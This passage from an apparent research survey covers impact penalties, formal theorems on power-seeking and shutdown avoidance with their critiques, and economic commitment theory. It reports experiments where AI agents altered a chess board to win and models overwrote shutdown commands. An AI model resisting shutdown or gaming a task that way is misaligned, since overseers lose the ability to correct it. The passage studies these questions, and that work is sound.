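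Attainable utility preservation has been extended furthest beyond small grids. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that it works even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards and scales to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same form of penalty to language-model agents, with evaluators' scores in place of the auxiliary rewards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, despite the door example, and penalizes only negative effects.

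Other recent work on language-model agents examines whether one can undo a particular action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies an agent's planned tool uses by whether their effects can be exactly reversed, compensated for, reversed only with difficulty, or not reversed at all. It warns that an undo command alone does not justify letting an agent act without approval. Someone must also have the earlier state and permission to restore it, and the action must not have had irreversible effects elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's accumulated information, which a program can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which may be permanent.

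Like unreachability, the label "irreversible" does not by itself distinguish deleting one file from deleting a hundred. *POLAR* (2026) uses a graded score instead, and shows an action's side effects before the agent takes it.

A remaining objection is that these penalties protect the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) explains that the future-task reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. In the discussion of Krakovna's 2020 post, Turner acknowledged that attainable utility preservation would not register a vase broken on the other side of the planet. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) instead judges an action by its consequences for other people.

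Balogh scores each action by the least harm to people that the agent can still guarantee afterwards. In one test, a thirsty person needs water within two steps, but the available water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it, so that action scores 0.2 even though nobody has been harmed yet. Replacing the water at once scores 1. When Balogh removed the look-ahead, agents let people go without water in cases where they could have helped. The method still depends on which outcomes remain possible, but the designer has to specify in advance what counts as harm.

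## When most goals favour keeping options open

Designers add an impact penalty to stop an agent from destroying options while it works on a task. But options are useful for most tasks, so an agent might protect some of them, including the option to keep running, even without a penalty. Turner and colleagues set out to prove this. They measured power by how well an agent could do across many possible goals, and found conditions under which this utility-based measure agrees with a comparison of options. Their theorems became a leading formal argument that advanced AI systems would resist shutdown. Critics, now including Turner, dispute how much we can infer from the theorems about real systems.

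### What each term in POWER does

Turner and colleagues write the name of their measure in capitals. For a state $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, it is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $R$ is a goal, expressed as a reward for every state, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in $s$ can collect. $E_R$ averages over goals, so the result describes how well the agent could achieve goals in general rather than one particular goal.

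The other two terms correct this average. The agent receives $R(s)$ in its current state whatever it does next, so the formula subtracts it. The weights on all later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dividing by that sum gives an average reward per later step, which stays finite.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is in a shutdown state that it can never leave. If the state's reward is $R$, the total discounted reward is $10R$. Subtracting the present reward leaves $9R$, and multiplying by $0.1/0.9$ gives $R$. If $R$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2.

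Now suppose a state leads to $n$ permanent end states, the agent can choose any of them, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, whatever the agent collects on the way becomes a negligible part of the total, and only the best end state matters:

$$\text{POWER} = E[\text{best of } n] = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is the formula from the corridor calculation, so in this setting POWER and a count of end states always rank situations the same way.

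The agreement depends on which goals are averaged. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. For a patient agent, POWER is also nearly equal in states it can easily move between, and large differences come from steps that are hard to undo. If two states are one certain step apart in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the centre and a corner of the 5 by 5 grid differ by at most 0.04.

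### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down for good. Each room has an entrance, an upper corner and a lower corner. From the entrance, the agent goes to either corner, and it can then move between the corners but never return to the entrance. It can stay in any corner except the upper one in the left room, which it has to leave after one step.

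Each room has three reachable states, so counting options gives both rooms the same score. But for a patient agent that cares only about the upper corner, the right room is twice as good, because in the left room the agent can be in that corner only every other step.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare policies by their visit patterns, which list a policy's discounted visits to each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in the lower corner and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to it. One that alternates between the two corners makes 5.26 to the lower corner and 4.74 to the upper. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states, of its discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. Policies with the same visit pattern are therefore equally good for every goal, which isn't true of policies that merely reach the same states.

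The table assumes independent uniform rewards and, in its last two columns, no discounting.

| First move | Reachable states | Visit patterns | POWER on arrival | Best first move for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 23.5% of goals |
| Left room | 3 | 4 | 0.583 | 29.4% of goals |
| Right room | 3 | 6 | 0.667 | 47.1% of goals |

In the right room, the agent gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. In the left room, it has to spend at least half its time in the lower corner, so it gets the average of 1/2 and 2/3.

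### What "most" means in the theorem

Suppose we relabel the states by swapping each part of the left room with the matching part of the right room. Each of the left room's four visit patterns then becomes one of the right room's six. In the paper's terms, the right room's set of patterns contains a copy of the left room's set. The right room's other two patterns both end with the agent staying in the upper corner.

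If an assignment of rewards makes left the better move, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right the better move. After the swap, the agent can earn at least as much on the right as it could on the left before, and no more on the left than it could on the right before. Every assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so among all the ways to permute a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

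In the theorem, "most" means only this. It allows a tie, and it doesn't imply that a real agent is equally likely to have any of the permuted goals. But the theorem holds for any initial set of rewards, not only for independent uniform ones.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses Pac-Man to illustrate why most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose the player can either be killed by a ghost immediately or survive to eat a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, death is best in two and a fruit is best in four.

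The comparison between left and right holds at every discount factor, but the comparison with shutdown assumes that the agent doesn't discount. An impatient agent may prefer a state it can occupy immediately to one it must reach through an entrance. Without discounting, only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters, so permanent shutdown has a counterpart in each room, staying in the lower corner forever.

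More generally, the paper proves that agents without discounting tend not to end up in any one particular state. This applies to a spot on the floor as much as to shutdown, but an agent can cross the spot and move on. It can't leave a shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid entering one.

A move that leads to a state with more POWER is not always better for most goals. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second move is best for two-thirds of goals. The more powerful state gives access to three end states, but the agent can also reach two of them from the other state, so the more powerful state is a detour for an agent that wants one of those two.

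POWER is also defined for an agent that knows what its actions do. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can buy a ticket counts as able to win. Turner and colleagues compare two routes. The first leads to two end states that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the second route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but an agent that hasn't discovered those two actions can expect a reward of only 1/2 from it. Turner and colleagues also offer a variant of POWER based on the policies an agent actually knows.

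### Thorstad's objections

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that the theorems do not support fears of an AI catastrophe. Those fears rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Thorstad replies that agents don't pursue everything they would find useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. A catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

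An agent can seek POWER without taking anything from others. For example, an agent that wants to save whales seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad uses Dreamland, a network of harmless states, to challenge the method of counting goals. Suppose Dreamland replaces shutdown in the two-room example and has 100 connected states, and the agent can stay in any of them. Dreamland then contains a copy of each room, and with independent uniform rewards and no discounting, entering it is the best choice for 97% of goals. If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers can easily fix the problem by giving every agent a Dreamland. If defenders instead reply that the dream states are all worth about the same, they abandon the counting method.

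That reply may weaken the defenders' case less than Thorstad suggests. Suppose an agent's goals depend on features that states can share, such as whether the agent is counting sheep. The 100 dream states then have the same value, and Dreamland is best for only 23.5% of goals, like the shutdown state it replaced. But the same reasoning applies to the rooms. If the agent doesn't care which corner it is in, each of the three first moves is best for a third of goals. Two-thirds of goals still favour avoiding shutdown, but only because there are two different rooms. The counting argument can therefore still hold with Dreamland included if someone first decides which differences matter, as with the red and blue cars.

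Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't predict what an actual agent wants from facts about permuted rewards. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffle these values among the four acts, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the arrangements. But the person's upbringing and moral learning did not pick their values at random, so it wasn't luck that kept them from becoming a criminal. Thorstad argues that a highly intelligent AI system, trained on reasonably good data, would not get its values at random either.

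### From optimal agents to trained ones

Another weakness is that real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability. Suppose that whenever a decision procedure's settings make it choose from a small set of outcomes, $n$ permutations of those settings make it choose from a larger set instead. If the permuted settings are all distinct, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

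The condition covers agents that maximize reward and an agent that picks its end state at random, but not an agent that chooses death whatever its settings. The random agent ignores its goal, so an agent can count as "seeking power" in this theorem just by tending to end up in the larger set.

Retargetability can also be a property of a training method. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. Suppose a method trains an agent that can reach both, and the agent stays in the first room because the key gives more reward. Swapping the two rewards would then make it leave to get the sword. DQN, an older method, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that capable agents would therefore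 tend to seek power in the real world.

This example permutes the values of a few items, not the values of every possible screen, so duplicate screens would not affect it. That helps against Dreamland, but not against Thorstad's objection about permutations. Retargetability shows that other rewards would have produced a different agent, but not that developers are likely to choose those rewards. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warned that one without dangerous incentives may be hard to find.

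*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. For example, experimenters trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit that training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

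Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can permute those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a goal that favours staying on. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour staying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour staying on.

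The agent must be patient enough for the repeated visits to add up to more than one discounted visit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this holds for any state that the agent can reach with certainty within 22 steps and then stay in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 459 steps. Nine such states are enough for 90% of goals to favour staying on.

The formula is the same as for POWER, but here it gives a share of goals instead of an average reward. The two match because, for independent uniform values, the average of the best of $n$ equals the chance that the best beats one further value.

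This result is proved mathematically rather than shown by experiment, and Krakovna and Kramar list its assumptions: the agent learns a goal, that goal is drawn at random from those consistent with its training, and the agent can't reach any training state from the new situation. The random draw is the least plausible assumption. Even the CoinRun agent learned a simple rule that pointed to the end of the level, rather than arbitrary preferences about unfamiliar states.

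### Turner's change of mind

Turner later endorsed an argument against drawing conclusions about trained networks from counts of this kind. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, a function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new problem correctly. The trained network nevertheless solved new problems. Training evidently favours some functions heavily over others, and counting functions does not account for this.

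In a 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, and estimated a probability of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. Turner has since called the two power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems. By September 2024, Turner was also less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment.

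Turner's main reason is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, reward is a signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during training, and the agent may never adopt it as a goal. Turner also now considers it misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. None of this affects the proofs. Turner still thinks the theorems may be informative about agents that plan towards goals of their own. He also thinks the paper on retargetability has a better chance of applying to realistic agents than the first paper.

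### Random desires without a reward function

Other philosophers have studied instrumental convergence without assuming that rewards add up over time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an agent randomly selected desires and asks which choices rationality then favours. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

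An agent can be biased towards leaving choices for later even if it has no bias between complete plans. Suppose three plans are equally likely to be best, and two of them begin by going right. Going right is then the best first step two times out of three. But plans that keep more options open may also leave more to chance, so this bias can conflict with another that Gallow describes, against leaving things to chance. Gallow has said that it is hard to tell which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

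Thorstad uses this result to question whether an agent that values options would disempower people. Disempowering people would leave fewer independent agents to deal with, which could close off some options. An agent can also favour having options without favouring making them as secure as possible.

Gallow also does not find that such an agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival, which seems to conflict with the shutdown result. Part of the difference may come from how one describes shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' example, shutdown is a single state in which nothing further happens. But an agent that cares about the outside world could see many possible futures after its own shutdown and prefer some of them to any in which it survives.

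In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the original idea. Tarsney uses finite decision trees whose final outcomes the agent may value in any way, and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But Tarsney proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. If one choice makes A or B possible and another makes C or D possible, the better choice may depend entirely on what the agent wants.

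The ranking is more informative near the top. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as an agent with fewer options, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This doesn't settle how many agents will have that chance, or whether training will already have made them averse to taking it.

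Another argument for expecting agents to avoid shutdown does not depend on counting goals. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that shutdown interferes with any goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time. Other things equal, such an agent does better if humans are less likely to override it. This argument avoids Thorstad's objection about permutations, but it assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. Clark also accepts that it shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The agent might still have stronger reasons to allow shutdown, just as most people would like more money but have stronger reasons not to rob a bank.

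### Evidence from trained systems

Clark separates what researchers have proved or measured from what they infer about current AI. The theorems cover optimal agents in environments with the right symmetries, and they cover trained agents under the assumptions listed above. POWERplay, a software toolkit that Harris released in 2022, measures the incentives in small grid worlds, including some with several agents. Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

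Experiments on language models have so far tested this only indirectly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, says that experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one experiment, AI agents playing chess against Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. In another, experimenters told language models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

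These results show that models sometimes resist or evade limits, but not that they do so to keep options open. A model with a strong trained habit of finishing its work might also override a shutdown command halfway through a set of problems. To test the theorems directly, researchers could train many agents on permuted rewards and vary how many distinct outcomes an agent can still reach if it stays on. If the theorems apply, agents should avoid shutdown more often as that number rises. Researchers could then test Thorstad's objection by training the same agents on rewards that developers would realistically choose.

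## Gaining by giving up options

A person who chooses alone can ignore an unwanted option, which is why Kreps could assume that a larger menu is never worse. When there is an opponent, however, an extra option can hurt the person who has it, because the opponent may take it into account. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Binding oneself by removing or penalizing one's own future options in advance is called commitment. The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then kept finding examples during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations.

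### Burning a bridge

A defending army holds some land and has a bridge behind it. An attacker decides whether to advance. If it does, the defender decides whether to fight or retreat across the bridge.

| What happens | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays away | 0 | 2 |
| The attacker advances and the defender retreats | 2 | 0 |
| The attacker advances and the defender fights | −1 | −1 |

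Once an attack has begun, the defender prefers retreating (0) to fighting (−1). The attacker can work this out, so it advances and gets 2, and the defender gets 0. If the defender burns the bridge beforehand, it has to fight any attack. The attacker would now lose 1 by advancing, so it stays away and the defender gets 2. As in zugzwang, the defender does better with fewer moves, but here it can remove the unwanted move.

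This works only if the attacker sees the fire. An attacker that doesn't know about it will advance, and the defender will get −1, which is worse than if it had left the bridge alone. An attacker that sees the fire may still advance if it doubts that the defender is trapped. Suppose it thinks there is a probability $q$ that the defender has boats hidden nearby and will escape. It then expects to gain $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$ by advancing, so it attacks if $q$ is above 1/3.

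The act must also be hard to undo. If the defender could rebuild the bridge in an hour, the attacker would expect the defender to rebuild it and retreat. The defender must also act before the attacker commits. If the attacking army can no longer turn back, burning the bridge only forces the defender to fight instead of retreating.

In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, a price the seller would accept if there were no hope of more. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would now refuse to pay $17,000, because the house would cost the buyer $22,000 in total.

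The forfeit has to be at least $4,000 to rule out every price above $16,000. With a forfeit of $3,000, the buyer would still accept any price below $17,000, and a seller who held out for nearly that much would leave the buyer with almost no gain. Schelling also points out that the seller can defeat this tactic by paying the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to accept, since it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

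The seller can use the same tactic. If the two negotiate by post and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, the buyer may be bound to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred one. Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. A driver who speeds up until they can't stop leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash, but if both do this at once, neither has that chance.

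### Firms that build first

Economists had a version of this idea before Schelling. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of the 1930s, one firm chooses its output before a rival does. Suppose the market price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 4 to make. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 2.67 units and earns 7.1. If one firm goes first, it does best by making 4 units. The rival then does best by making 2, so the price is 6, and the leader earns 8 and the rival earns 4.

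The leader gains only because it can't change its output later. Once the rival has settled on 2 units, the leader would earn 9 by cutting its output from 4 units to 3. If it could do this, the rival would expect the cut and produce more than 2, and both firms would return to 2.67. Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that the advantage is also fragile if the rival sees the leader's choice imperfectly. A rival that is sure the leader has made 4 units will treat any other reading as an error, so the leader can make 3 without the rival responding. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens later found that the advantage can survive small errors if firms sometimes randomize.

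In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1979; published in a journal in 1980) asked how an established firm can use investment to influence a newcomer's decision to enter. Suppose that, in the same market, the cost of 4 per unit is entirely the cost of building capacity. The established firm builds first, and a newcomer must pay a further 2.5 to enter. A firm that expected no rivals would build 4 units of capacity and earn 16. But a newcomer facing 4 units would earn 4 before the entry cost, so it would enter, and the established firm's profit would fall to 8. If the established firm builds 5 units, the newcomer can earn only 2.25 before the entry cost, which doesn't cover the 2.5, so it stays out and the established firm earns 15.

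Building more capacity strengthens the deterrent only up to a point. Michael Spence had argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity as a threat to flood the market if a rival appears. Dixit's model allows only threats that the firm would carry out. Suppose the established firm builds 8 units. After entry, its most profitable output is 5.33 units even though the rest of its capacity is free to use, so the newcomer can count on earning 1.78. If entry costs less than that, no amount of capacity will keep the newcomer out. If entry costs more than 4, the established firm's ordinary capacity of 4 units is already enough to deter entry.

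Looking tough can also backfire when a rival is going to enter anyway. *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lectures by Ellison, explains that when firms compete on price, an aggressive firm provokes its rival to cut prices too. Such a firm may gain by committing to be less aggressive, for example by promising to refund the difference to past customers if it ever lowers its price. That promise makes price cuts expensive, so both firms charge more, and the rival gains even more than the firm that made the promise.

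Ellison also presents a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a customer gives up the freedom to switch suppliers. The customer values a product at 1, and the current supplier makes it for 1/2. A possible entrant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the entrant enters if its cost is below 1/2, and competition brings the price down to 1/2. Otherwise the customer pays 1. The customer and the current supplier each gain 1/4 on average.

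The supplier now offers a contract under which the customer pays 3/4, or a penalty of 1/2 for buying elsewhere. To win the customer, an entrant has to charge 1/4 or less. The customer's gain is still 1/4, but the supplier's average profit rises to 5/16, so a slightly lower contract price would leave both better off. The entrant's average profit falls from 1/8 to 1/32.

### Evidence from casinos, drugs and drive-ins

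*Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* examined American casinos that faced plans for a new competitor nearby. These casinos expanded by 2,300 square feet on average, and an expansion of that size was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the competitor's plan would fail. Casinos did not respond when the new competitor was certain to open, so deterrence explains the expansions better than preparation for competition does. The ability to commit also depends on money. Cookson (2017), in *Leverage and strategic preemption*, found that casinos with little debt expanded by 30% when threatened, while heavily indebted ones did not expand.

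In 38 chemical industries, established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep rivals out. Successful deterrence is hard to detect, partly because a market where it worked looks the same as one that nobody wanted to enter.

One way around this is to compare markets of different sizes. In a small market no rival would come anyway, and in a large one nothing will keep rivals out, so firms have the most reason to deter entry in medium-sized markets. Ellison describes a study of 63 branded drugs that lost their patents between 1986 and 1992. Drug companies might deter makers of cheap copies by advertising less, since advertising also raises demand for the copies. Advertising was lowest for drugs in the second-smallest fifth by market size, where entry was most uncertain, though the pattern was only marginally significant. Airlines also cut fares when Southwest was about to serve both ends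 of a route. But an airline can raise its fares again the next day, so the cuts may work by making its costs look low rather than by committing it to anything.

Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, applied the same test to drive-in cinemas in 2,713 US counties between 1945 and 1957. They measured market size by the share of warm days, since early drive-ins closed in bad weather. Drive-ins were becoming cheaper to build and more profitable to run, so a firm had reason to wait, but waiting risked letting a rival enter first. They estimate that the incentive to enter before rivals raised the number of early entrants by as much as 50% in mid-sized markets without changing the long-run number of cinemas. It also raised entry costs by about 5% on average and lowered the firms' expected value by about 1%. Racing to be first can therefore leave firms slightly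 worse off when several can make the same commitment.

### Tempting items on a menu

People also bind themselves against their own later choices. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears. Blocking their ears was as important as the rope, because the crew then couldn't hear any order to release him.

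Robert Strotz studied such cases in 1955 by treating a person as having different preferences at different times. In the morning, someone prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but by lunchtime they will prefer the hamburger and order it if the restaurant serves both. The morning self therefore does better with a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish. This resembles the bridge game, with the lunchtime self in place of the attacker.

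Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, objected that this account makes it hard to say whether the person gains, since the lunchtime self loses an option it wanted. They instead gave the person one stable ranking of menus and added a cost for resisting temptation. Their main axiom, set betweenness, is that combining two menus gives something no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one:

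$$A \succsim B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succsim A \cup B \succsim B$$

A person who also meets Kreps's condition must be indifferent between the combined menu and the better of the two menus. This person therefore ranks menus by their best items, as someone with known tastes and no temptations would.

The dishes may again include lotteries, as in Dekel and colleagues' work on flexibility. If the ranking also meets the usual conditions for choices between lotteries, set betweenness holds exactly when the value of a menu is

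$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[\,u(x) + v(x)\,] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u$ is how good a dish is when it is the only one on the menu, and $v$ is how tempting it is. The person orders the dish with the highest $u + v$. Self-control makes them worse off by the gap in $v$ between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one they order.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a $u$ of 10 and a $v$ of 0. The hamburger has a $u$ of 6, and its $v$ is 3 on a day with a weak craving and 5 on a day with a strong one.

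| Menu | Weak craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 6 |
| Hamburger | 6 | 6 |

With a weak craving, the person orders the vegetarian dish from the full menu, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3. With a strong craving, they give in, and the full menu is worth no more than the hamburger alone. In Strotz's account, they would give in both times. In both columns, the vegetarian dish alone is worth more than the full menu. But adding the vegetarian dish to a menu with only the hamburger still helps when the craving is weak.

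The formula counts only the most tempting dish as a temptation. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that set betweenness excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, a dieter might not know whether they will crave cake or crisps. Suppose each craving is equally likely, and resisting it would lower the dieter's welfare by 3. Adding only cake to a healthy menu then lowers their welfare by 1.5 on average, and so does adding only crisps. Adding both lowers it by 3, because the menu will include whichever food they crave. The menu with both is therefore worse than either menu with just one of them, which set betweenness rules out.

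### Locked accounts and forfeited deposits

If people have such problems and know it, some should be willing to give up options for nothing in return. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that restricted access to their savings, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in the control group.

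A second experiment used a financial penalty instead of a lock. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers who were offered the account accepted. Even so, smokers who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. If the offer did nothing for people who refused it, this amounts to an increase of about 27 points among those who signed up. The effect was still there in surprise tests at twelve months, by which time the contract had ended. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as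 Giné and colleagues disclose.)

The other 89% may also have felt tempted, but a smoker who expects to fail the test anyway would only lose the deposit. People often misjudge whether they will fail. In Anett John's experiment in the Philippines, *When Commitment Fails*, clients chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for missing payments, and 55% defaulted. Like a house buyer whose forfeit is too small, they gave something up without changing what they would later do.

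### Too many jams

A long menu might also do harm when there is no opponent or temptation, because it is hard to choose from. In a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, published in 2000, shoppers in a grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. The smaller display therefore sold jam to about 12% of all passers-by and the larger one to about 2%.

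Later experiments did not show a general effect of this kind. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. A 2015 analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman explained some of these differences. Overload is more likely when the items are complex, the task is difficult, or people don't know what they like. So there is no fixed number of items beyond which a menu becomes worse, and someone who already knows they want apricot jam can probably choose from 24 jams without difficulty.

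### Whether commitment is a gain in power

One could reply that the defender gave up moves for a better outcome and lost no power by burning the bridge. This is true in this game if we measure power by what the defender wants and predict how the attacker will respond, because the probability that the defender can keep its land without a fight rises from 0 to 1.

Burning the bridge still lowers the defender's option count, from two outcomes after an attack (retreat or battle) to one (peace). It also lowers a worst-case measure, the payoff that the defender can guarantee, from 0 to −1, because an attacker that didn't mind losses could advance anyway.

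Another version of the reply counts the chance to burn the bridge as an option. A defender with a wooden bridge can keep it or burn it and gets 2, while a defender with a stone bridge that won't burn gets 0. The option to burn is therefore valuable, but more options still aren't always better. A defender who never had a bridge also gets 2, and adding a stone bridge gives that defender one more option but lowers the payoff to 0.

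The reply works less well for temptation. On the day with the weak craving, the person eats the vegetarian dish whether or not the hamburger is on the menu, so removing the hamburger doesn't make any meal easier to get, yet it is worth 3. With a strong craving, removing the hamburger changes what the person eats. But they could already have ordered the vegetarian dish, so its reach probability, which assumes the best possible policy, was already 1. Removing the hamburger raises that probability only if we follow Strotz and treat the lunchtime self as somebody else, whose choices the morning self can predict but not control.

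A defender of the reply could redefine the outcomes, so that eating a vegetarian lunch when no hamburger is on offer is a different outcome from eating the same lunch when one is. Gul and Pesendorfer do something similar when they let preferences depend on both the menu and the dish. Commitment then secures an outcome that was out of reach before. But any change to a menu also replaces all of its outcomes with new ones. A menu with both dishes no longer contains everything the vegetarian menu offers, so it is no longer clear which has more options.
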